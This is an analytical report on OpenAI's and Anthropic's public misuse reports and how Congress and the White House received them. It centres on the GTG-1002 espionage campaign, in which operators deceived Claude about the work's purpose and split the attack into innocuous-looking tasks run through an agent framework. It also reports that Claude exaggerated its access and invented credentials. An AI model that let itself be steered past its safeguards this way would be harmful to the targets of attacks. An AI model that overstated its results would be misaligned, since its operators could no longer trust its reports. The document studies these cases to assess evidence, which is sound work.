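# AI companies' reports of real-world misuse and their reception in Washington

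## What misuse reports are, and OpenAI's reports of 2024 and 2025

A misuse report is an AI developer's public account of people it caught using its models for harm. The developer writes it from its own records of which accounts were involved, what their users typed and what the model answered. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published its first in February 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes its own. The reports describe people ranging from state hackers who want help with their code to fraudsters translating messages for romance scams. Only the developers can see the underlying records, so officials in Washington have to judge evidence collected, selected and written up by companies whose products and reputations are at stake.

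Other evidence about AI and crime comes from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers stage the misuse themselves. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on hacking tasks with help from outside security experts. It wrote in its first report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), that the model added little to what people could already do with public tools. Anyone with access to the same model can repeat such a test, but it doesn't show what criminals actually do.

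A publicly confirmed incident has victims and investigators who can describe what happened. In November 2023, hackers compromised industrial controllers at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania. The local press covered the break-in, and CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued an advisory. A year later, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported that accounts apparently belonging to the same group, CyberAv3ngers, had asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices. Readers can verify the break-in independently, but they have only OpenAI's word for the questions to ChatGPT, and the link between the accounts and the group rests on an unnamed "credible source". OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT had played any part in the Aliquippa break-in.

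### How a company makes a case

Investigations often start with an automated signal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one improvement to his code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI's large-scale screening for hacking caught him anyway. Other cases begin with a tip from Microsoft or Meta. Twice, scammers texted an OpenAI investigator.

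Then people read the records and look for connected accounts. In May 2024 an outside security team warned OpenAI that a suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter, was emailing malicious attachments to OpenAI employees. Investigators analysed the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that also used it. They used ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise the prompts from those accounts. OpenAI wrote that such tools cut some steps from days to minutes, though the work still needs human judgement throughout.

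The next step is attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, usually stated with a level of confidence. Clues include the language of the prompts, activity that follows the working day in China, or an email address also used for phishing. Sometimes the clues are not enough. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had already documented. The overlap fitted what researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI declined to make the attribution itself.

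The company bans the accounts and shares information with others, mostly indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that let outsiders look for the same attacker. According to OpenAI's February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, suspected North Korean operators once pasted in code that contained the web addresses where they kept their malware. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the files.

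Publication is the last step. Most of the case studies describe the actor, the behaviour, the "completions" (what the model produced) and the impact, in that order.

### What the records leave out

A developer can see only what happens on its own platform. OpenAI can see a user draft a phishing email, but not whether anyone opened it. In one romance scam, the chats that scammers ran through ChatGPT mentioned transfers of thousands of dollars. OpenAI inferred that some victims had probably paid, but it could not see the payments. Operators also move between models, so one company's records may cover only one stage of an operation. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation (a covert attempt to sway opinion through fake identities, outlets or accounts). OpenAI could link it to an actor it had banned the year before only after Anthropic published its findings.

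The company also chooses which cases to report. In its first report, OpenAI promised to disclose state-linked misuse "when warranted", and it described the October 2024 cases as a sample. It gave no rule for choosing cases. The reports cover only people who were caught, so they offer little evidence about more careful people or those who run freely downloadable models on their own machines.

The reports' most awkward omission for a policymaker is a base rate. They give no figure for how many accounts investigators examined, how many they cleared, or what share of all misuse the published networks represent. OpenAI came closest in October 2025, when it wrote that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "millions of times a month", and up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. Taken at face value, that implies at least several hundred thousand scam uses a month, while the same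 report describes a handful of scam networks. The report does not explain how OpenAI reached either figure or what counts as one use.

The reports still have value, and the security industry can be too cynical about them. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, gives AI companies some credit for disclosure even when their motives are partly self-serving, and objects to judging them by the standards of the best security vendors.

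### From five hacking groups to forty networks

In February 2024, OpenAI reported that it and Microsoft had found five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's services, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups used the models to translate technical papers, find coding errors and draft what were probably phishing emails. The report was short, with about a sentence on each group, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, welcomed it as tangible evidence of risks that safety researchers had until then only predicted.

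OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) covered five propaganda operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by an Israeli company called STOIC. All mixed AI text with older material, and none won a real audience. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusals as posts.

The case closest to American politics was an Iranian operation, Storm-2035, which OpenAI reported on 16 August 2024. The operation had used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites that posed as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative, and comments for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. One account posted under #DumpTrump and another under #DumpKamala. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), most of the posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI built on work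 that Microsoft had published about the same operation a week earlier.

By October 2024, OpenAI had counted more than 20 operations since the start of the year, and by October 2025, more than 40 networks since the series began. The count is cumulative, depends on how many investigators are looking, and gives a set of five Iranian accounts the same weight as a scam compound, so the rise does not show that misuse doubled. The series has continued into 2026.

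### Three cases, and how OpenAI rated them

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he became a co-author of OpenAI's reports. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories by how far an operation spreads. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category 2 operation reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both, and a Category 3 operation reaches both. In Category 4 mainstream media amplify the material, and in Category 5 celebrities or political candidates do. Category 6 is for operations that prompt a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. The scale is attractive because investigators can apply it immediately, using public data. Of the eleven influence operations that OpenAI rated in its three reports of 2025, eight were in Category 2 and one was in Category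 1.

The highest rating went to "Sponsored Discontent", OpenAI's name for an operation in its February report. Its users wrote their prompts in Chinese, mostly during Chinese business hours. They had ChatGPT write short attacks on Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School, but the attacks had little effect. They also used it to translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them into long pieces about American decline, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador then ran, often on the same day. OpenAI put this in Category 4.

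The match between the generated text and the published articles is good evidence, and OpenAI printed nineteen headlines so that others could look them up. The rating is less well supported, because some of the breakout into mainstream media was probably advertising. One article carried a "sponsored" label, and the users had translated what looked like receipts from a news organisation. OpenAI based the rating on the sites' wide readership and said it could not tell how many people had engaged with the articles.

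"Sneer Review", a case in the June report, shows that a developer can see evidence of misuse that nobody else can. This network, again probably Chinese, posted videos and messages on TikTok and X, then replied to them from other accounts. One target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. The video attacking her displayed 199 comments, which would have looked to a visitor like the responses of many people, but OpenAI's records showed that the network had generated 220 comments for it. The operators also had ChatGPT draft a performance review of their work, and the steps it described matched what investigators saw online. Two of the TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3 if the engagement was authentic, and said it would lower the rating if more of it proved fake.

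The surveillance cases got no rating, since they had no audience to measure. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. ChatGPT helped write the proposal but did not build anything. Users in the "Peer Review" network, described in the February report, had gone further. They polished sales pitches for a tool that supposedly sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West, and one of them debugged code for it. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the systems in the October cases, and it judged that individuals, not institutions, were behind the activity. The records are therefore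 decent evidence that someone wanted to sell or build such systems, but they don't establish that the systems exist.

Outsiders can correct the parts of a report that concern the public internet, as they did with OpenAI's account of "Stop News", a Russian operation. OpenAI put the operation in Category 3 in October 2024 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, because the operators had exploited technical flaws to plant their articles without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 a year later and explained why.

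*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral but measures poorly those that don't need to. OpenAI ran into this problem with "VAGue Focus", a probably Chinese operation in the June report. Its users posed as journalists and consultants, translated offers to pay for classified documents, and polished letters to a US senator about a nomination. An operation like that succeeds if one well-placed person replies. OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of Category 2 and said that it lacked the evidence to assess the rest.

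### Old methods, faster

OpenAI's main conclusion, which hardly changed from its first report to the one in October 2025, was that threat actors (the people or groups behind malicious operations) added AI to their existing methods and gained no new offensive capability from it. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence of new tactics".

OpenAI counts a model's help as "novel" only if the user could not have got the same thing from public sources. By that test, a model that makes a mediocre hacker twice as fast has contributed nothing novel. The company's own cases show real gains of this smaller kind. One set of accounts overlapped with hackers whom security firms already tracked and who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese with ChatGPT and used it to repair their tools. OpenAI judged that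 this helped them make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and fix problems more quickly. OpenAI also stressed that its models had refused openly malicious requests. However, the refusals are only limited reassurance, because the users mostly asked for innocuous-looking pieces and seem to have assembled them elsewhere.

Other developers saw much the same pattern. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which examines reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that attackers use language models to speed up their work and rarely for novel attacks. The companies' agreement is some evidence for this, though all three were describing only the people they caught on their own products. The agreement also reflects a particular period. In November 2025, a month after OpenAI's October report, Anthropic disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign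 by a group it calls GTG-1002.

### The reception in Washington

Congress had worried about AI and elections before any misuse reports existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told it in 2023 that he was "nervous" about the threat to election integrity, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is being used to disrupt elections around the world, OpenAI warns*. The Iranian case of August 2024 came during a presidential campaign. It was the first operation focused on US elections that OpenAI had found and removed, according to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024). Within three days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had circulated a brief on it, *OpenAI Deactivates Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Involved in Influence Operation* (2024).

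Officials mostly talked about foreign interference in general, with AI as one part of it. On 18 September 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee questioned executives of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft about foreign threats to the election. They discussed disinformation, foreign ownership of platforms, threats to election workers and content moderation, according to *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2024), a summary by the consulting firm Tiber Creek Group. The Record's *'Iran vs. Trump, and Russia vs. Harris'* (2024) reported that the companies cited limited visibility into the threats and concerns about free speech.

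Five days later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, said Russia and Iran were using generative AI in their election efforts. AI was speeding up parts of the work, but the agencies had not seen it "revolutionize such operations", according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). An ODNI official called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", Michigan Public (2024) reported. Cait Conley, a senior adviser at CISA, told VOA that generative AI would not fundamentally introduce new threats to that election. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, was more alarmed. He wrote to CISA on 27 September that AI alone had not changed the threat landscape but had "supercharged the threats", according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2024).

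ODNI's view is close to what OpenAI had been publishing since May. The two may not be fully independent, because OpenAI said it had shared intelligence on Storm-2035 with the government in August. None of the official statements quoted here cites an OpenAI report, though officials may well have used the reports without naming them. Warner's public credit for disclosure that September went to the administration, for its regular notices of foreign election interference (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Statement of Chairman Warner on Iranian Election Influence Efforts*, 2024).

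A year later, in September 2025, Warner and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, wrote to the new Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, concerned that she might have told the agencies to stop disclosing attempted interference. They demanded a briefing, according to *Warner, Padilla Demand Urgent Briefing on Foreign Election Threats From Gabbard* (2025), from Warner's office. If they were right, company reports would make up a larger share of what the public hears about such operations, with less government information to check them against.

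### "Democratic AI"

From 2025, OpenAI opened its reports with its own message for Washington. The 2024 reports had opened with security or that year's elections. The announcement of the February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), began with the company's Economic Blueprint, a policy paper from the month before. The June and October reports began with its submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. In nearly the same words each time, OpenAI called on government to adopt "common-sense rules" against "actual harms" and to support "democratic AI", by which it means AI shaped by the democratic principles it says America has always stood for. This includes keeping AI tools away from authoritarian regimes that would use them to control their citizens or coerce other states.

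The case studies lend this some support. Four of the ten in June probably had a Chinese origin, and a plan to track Uyghur travellers is the kind of use the argument warns about. Other cases fit it badly. In the code for the "Peer Review" surveillance tool, the model most often listed as the engine of its analysis was Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. Several of the influence operations were commercial jobs in electoral politics. STOIC was an Israeli firm. A company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates was behind the fake youth movement that backed one candidate for Ghana's presidency. In the Philippines, a marketing company posted masses of comments on TikTok and Facebook praising the country's elected president, and used ChatGPT to write the sales pitch as well.

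## Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign, and the dispute over its evidence

In August 2025, three months before it disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to extort money from organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) said the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code, a coding tool in which the model can run commands as well as write them. Used this way, Claude is an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools. Claude helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

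Anthropic called this "vibe hacking". In November, it wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop directing operations" in that summer case, whereas GTG-1002 had left most of the work to the model.

Anthropic's original account of the August case weakens that contrast. In August it wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network and which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In the November case, people made the strategic decisions. The main change was that a person stepped in less often and could attack many targets at once. The decisions left to Claude were no more important than before, and perhaps less important.

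### What Anthropic disclosed in November

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The hackers had attacked roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, up to four according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic told the newspaper that the hackers had not broken into the US government but would not say whether they had tried.

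The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They had also built a framework, meaning software that handed tasks to many copies of the model and kept track of the results. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases:

1. People chose the targets.
2. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, several targets at a time.
3. It looked for weaknesses and tested whether they would let an attacker in.
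4. It collected passwords and other credentials, and used them to reach further into the network.
5. It searched the data it found there and sorted it by intelligence value.
6. It documented the work throughout, so that another operator could pick it up later.

A person had to approve the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic's web summary of the same title (2025) estimates that each hacking campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points."

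Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would exaggerate its access, so people had to review its output. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, since it weakens the company's main claim.

The same errors make the evidence harder to assess. The investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyse records in which Claude itself had reported successes that never happened. Anthropic wrote that its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions, but it did not explain how it did this or how people checked Claude's analysis. It also wrote that the group had apparently passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and did not give its evidence. If the group did pass on its access, banning the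 accounts ended its use of Claude but may not have ended the intrusions.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The report's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work "independently". Anthropic put the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". It said the operation's speed, request volume and activity patterns confirmed the figure. But it did not define a unit of work, give a rule for counting, or say how many of the 30 operations it had measured.

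The report contains two worked examples, one about finding and exploiting a weakness and one about extracting a database. Each lists what Claude did and what the operator did, with a range of times, which allows a rough check of the operator's share of the work. In the first example, the operator's share of the time is smallest if the operator spent two minutes and Claude four hours, and largest if the operator spent ten minutes and Claude one hour. One can also count the actions listed for each.

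| Unit | Claude | People | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Time, extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |
| Listed actions, exploiting a weakness | 14 | 2 | 13% |
| Listed actions, extracting a database | 9 | 2 | 18% |

The human share is mostly below Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 percent when measured by time, and within that range in both examples when measured by listed actions. Anthropic might have reached its figure by counting actions, but the count depends on how finely one divides the work. The first example groups Claude's 14 actions under five numbered tasks, and counting those tasks instead raises the human share to 29 percent.

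Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified to two House subcommittees on 17 December, but his testimony left the matter unsettled. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said in his written statement that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's "tasks", but in his spoken statement he said 80 to 90 percent of the work "that previously required humans to do". These are different quantities, because a model can generate many tasks that no human team would have bothered with. He also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, which would make the human share about 9 percent.

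None of these figures includes the work of building the framework. Klein described this work as "human intensive" and the hardest part of the whole system, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The word "tactical" in the full report arguably excludes such preparation, but Anthropic dropped the word from its web summary and wrote that AI performed "80-90% of the campaign". The group could reuse the framework on every target, so the labour per target may have been small, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell.

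Anthropic wrote that the model's fabrications forced the operators into "careful validation of all claimed results". In the report's examples, however, the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing up to four hours of the model's work, which seems too short for careful validation. Either they checked less carefully than Anthropic said, or the examples leave out some of the checking.

Knowing what percentage of the work Claude did also doesn't establish who was planning it. In one passage, Anthropic describes Claude as the "orchestration system" that split each attack into smaller jobs. In the next paragraph, it describes Claude as carrying out specific actions while separate "orchestration logic" tracks the attack and moves it from phase to phase. If ordinary software written by the hackers decided what came next, Claude did a lot of work with little autonomy.

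On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected part of its evidence on speed. Its web summary had said that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". The corrected version says it made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", and a note at the foot of the page records the change. The original wording overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds at least. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing each instruction, so it remains good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show what percentage of the work was automated.

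Later papers have repeated Anthropic's figure of "80 to 90 percent". *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) does so in a discussion of export controls and treats the campaign as "a qualitative change". *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, also repeats the figure. Both cite Anthropic, so they add no independent support. The published details make it quite believable that the model did most of the hands-on work, but the figure is best read as a rough impression of how much.

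### The missing indicators

Security researchers began criticizing the report within a day. Their most practical complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher based in Britain, wrote on LinkedIn, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." In a post quoted by The Stack, an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn listed what such reports normally include: web domains linked to the campaign, file fingerprints, the names of the tools, the techniques matched to a standard catalogue, and recommendations for defenders. Anthropic's report included almost none of these. The security news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer, according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*.

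Other companies had shown that a report could disclose more. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators for another group, which it believed was linked to China and used language models in its attacks. Volexity also explained that no single clue proved the group was using AI, but that the pace and variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions together suggested it.

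Klein replied that the indicators existed and that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop, but the company did not want to release them to the public. Graham repeated under oath that Anthropic had collected the indicators and "took steps to share these with partners", including other leading AI developers.

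This answers the suspicion that Anthropic had no technical evidence, at least for anyone who believes two named company officials, one of them under oath. It does not help organisations outside those circles search their own logs for the group. Withholding indicators can be justified, for example to keep the hackers from learning what investigators know, but Klein did not give CyberScoop a reason. The partners could check parts of the story, but neither Klein nor Graham named them or reported their findings.

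### Familiar tools and few successes

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He thought the campaign should probably have no effect on defenders' daily work. Anthropic had largely conceded the point about the techniques in its report, writing that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools for testing security. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

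Anthropic answers that the campaign was new because of the labour it saved. Klein said that a human operator could now "scale themselves fairly dramatically", and that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. Defenders can still struggle if the same number of hackers can launch ten times as many attacks, even though Beaumont may well be right that existing defences would catch such tools. Anthropic's account also fits what OpenAI had been reporting since 2024, that hackers used AI to do familiar things faster, but in November one person could hand over more of the work.

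Because Anthropic didn't name the tools, outsiders can't test either side of this argument. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which standard software could have done. She also asked how often people had to intervene and how reliable the model's output was, and she requested prompts, code samples and failures. The later testimony added a little detail about the failures but nothing about the rest.

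Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the central claim. He did not believe that attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Evidence from earlier in 2025 is mixed. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out that Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University had found that virtually no popular language model could attack a network of several machines on its own. But CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Others could therefore get a model to do what the attackers did, or something close to it, and the NYU work suggests that a good framework makes up for much of what a model can't do alone.

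TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes a case from the first half of 2026 in which an AI agent carried out its own reconnaissance and moved through a victim's network. This case makes the kind of attack Anthropic described more plausible and Tentler's doubt harder to sustain as a general view, but it does not confirm what happened in September 2025.

The campaign's results were modest. Four successes in 30 attempts would be a rate of 13 percent, and Anthropic never published what the hackers took. Graham acknowledged in his statement that most of the attempts had failed, but said the story was not about "what the attack was able to accomplish". His reply is partly reasonable, because a spy agency can tolerate many failures if each attempt takes an operator only a few minutes. But Anthropic gave no success rate for human teams attacking similar targets, so the 13 percent figure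 doesn't establish whether the model made the group better at breaking in or only let it try more often.

Daniel Card, another security researcher, dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Anthropic does have a product to sell, and it ended the report by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense" and by advising security teams to experiment with AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the people behind such warnings of wanting regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to a company's own advantage. Such motives are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't show that the account is false. The report was also embarrassing for Anthropic, because its safeguards had failed to stop a group that it considered hostile. Graham testified that detection came up to two weeks after the first confirmed offensive activity.

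### Who was behind it

Anthropic stated with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its report gave no reasons, as The Record noted. China's foreign ministry replied that the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic later supplied much of the missing support for its attribution.

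Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. He said the operators worked from nine to six, "like a standard bureaucrat", took weekends off and went quiet during a Chinese holiday. He also said there was further evidence he could not reveal. In December, Graham gave subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security much the same grounds: technical evidence from the network the group had used to hide its location, targets that fitted known Chinese interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks, and Chinese national holidays.

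These clues differ in strength. Several other places share China's time zone, and a careful impostor could keep Chinese office hours. The holidays rule out more suspects, but neither man named a holiday or gave a date that outsiders could check. The choice of targets is suggestive, though most intelligence services are interested in technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic has not published the list of targets. The infrastructure is potentially the strongest evidence, because servers shared with earlier operations can link the attackers to a known group, but it is also the evidence the public knows least about.

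Some experts found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their place she would have built something in-house, and she concluded that "they did want to be seen", perhaps as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that the hackers chose Claude because American models were the best available. OpenAI had already caught suspected Chinese hackers using ChatGPT for routine work, so the choice of an American product is weak evidence against Anthropic's attribution. Only Saade's reasoning supports the theory that the hackers were sending a message.

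MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, now lists the campaign and describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor. That description is more cautious than Anthropic's, and the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger one.

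## How Congress and the White House responded to the espionage report

Politicians doubted Anthropic's report much less than security researchers did. Soon after it appeared, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told people on social media to "wake the f up", according to Common Dreams. He wrote that AI was "going to destroy us" unless the country made regulating it a priority at once.

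Yann LeCun replied that Murphy was being "played". According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. LeCun had his own interest in the matter, since Meta, which he was reportedly preparing to leave, gives such models away. The exchange was about regulation and motives and added no evidence about what the hackers had done.

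### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October, a month before the report, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He wrote that the company was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His complaint was about state AI laws, and he made it before Anthropic had disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, so it was not a judgement on the evidence for that campaign.

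Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said he wanted to encourage responsible innovation and avoid the "reactive, restrictive" approach he thought had been taken to nuclear power, The Decoder reported. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal of "inaccurate claims" about the company, pointing out that it had publicly praised some of President Trump's executive orders on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). The investor Reid Hoffman, who said his firm has money in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", according to Fortune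 (2025).

Anthropic's agreement with the administration on other subjects doesn't answer Sacks's complaint, which was about the rules on which they disagreed. Clark's point about nuclear power comes closer to answering it. If a serious accident would bring harsher rules anyway, a company could sincerely want mild ones first and also profit from them. What Anthropic asked Congress for in December, when it had a real attack to cite, is a better test of its motives.

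### Two letters

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Amodei to testify. The letter came from three Republicans, committee chair Andrew Garbarino and subcommittee chairs Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen. On 2 December Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, head of the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Hassan's office (2025) published that letter.

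| | House letter | Senate letter |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30 | 30 |
| Claude's share | 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical workload" | 80 to 90 percent of the operation, "without any human involvement" |
| Points where people decided | Kept | Left out |
| Claude's invented findings | Kept | Left out |
| Anthropic's view limited to Claude | Left out | Left out |
| Sources on the attack | Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal | Anthropic |

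The House letter summarized the report more carefully than the senators' letter did. The chairmen wrote that people had stepped in at strategic decision points and that some of the credentials Claude reported were fabricated. The senators mentioned neither point, and their phrase "without any human involvement" went further than Anthropic's own claims, even those in its looser web summary. Both letters left out Anthropic's caveat, stated twice in its report, that it could see only how the hackers used Claude.

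Neither letter cited independent evidence. Eleven of the twelve footnotes in the House letter cite Anthropic's report, and the twelfth cites a Wall Street Journal story that drew on interviews with the company. In the Senate letter, every footnote on the attack cites Anthropic, and the only other footnote cites the law on ONCD's role.

The press releases were even less precise. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described an autonomous attack "against the U.S. company", which wrongly implied that the hackers had broken into Anthropic rather than used its product to attack others. In *Senators Hassan, Ernst Sound Alarm on Chinese AI-Enabled Hackers*, Hassan's office presented the campaign as the first known cyberattack with minimal human intervention, a claim the letter had attributed to Anthropic.

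The senators did, however, ask the better questions. They gave Cairncross until 9 January 2026 to answer six:

1. When did Anthropic tell ONCD, or an agency it works with, about the attack?
2. Which agencies were investigating, and how were they helping Anthropic and the victims?
3. Had the group targeted US agencies or contractors, and had it succeeded?
4. Did ONCD know of other attacks in which an AI agent had played a similar part?
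5. How would ONCD work with AI companies to limit such attacks and the damage they do?
6. How could Congress help?

Answers to the first four questions would have given Congress information to compare with Anthropic's account. ONCD did not immediately comment when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the letter. Neither Cairncross nor the senators appear to have published any reply to it. The White House also seems not to have commented publicly on the report itself.

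### The hearing of 17 December

The House committee had invited three chief executives: Amodei, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud, and Eddy Zervigon of Quantum XChange, which sells protection against code-breaking by quantum computers. Garbarino said a foreign adversary had carried out "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*. Of the three, only Zervigon came himself. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, and Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice president for security engineering. The fourth witness was Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who had run security at Twitter.

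Graham was a sensible choice for questions about what models can do, but he was less useful on Anthropic's dealings with the government. Brecheen asked him which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with the company, so that he could thank it. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know. Anthropic had said it coordinated with "authorities", but the hearing did not establish which ones or when, which were the first two things Hassan and Ernst had asked.

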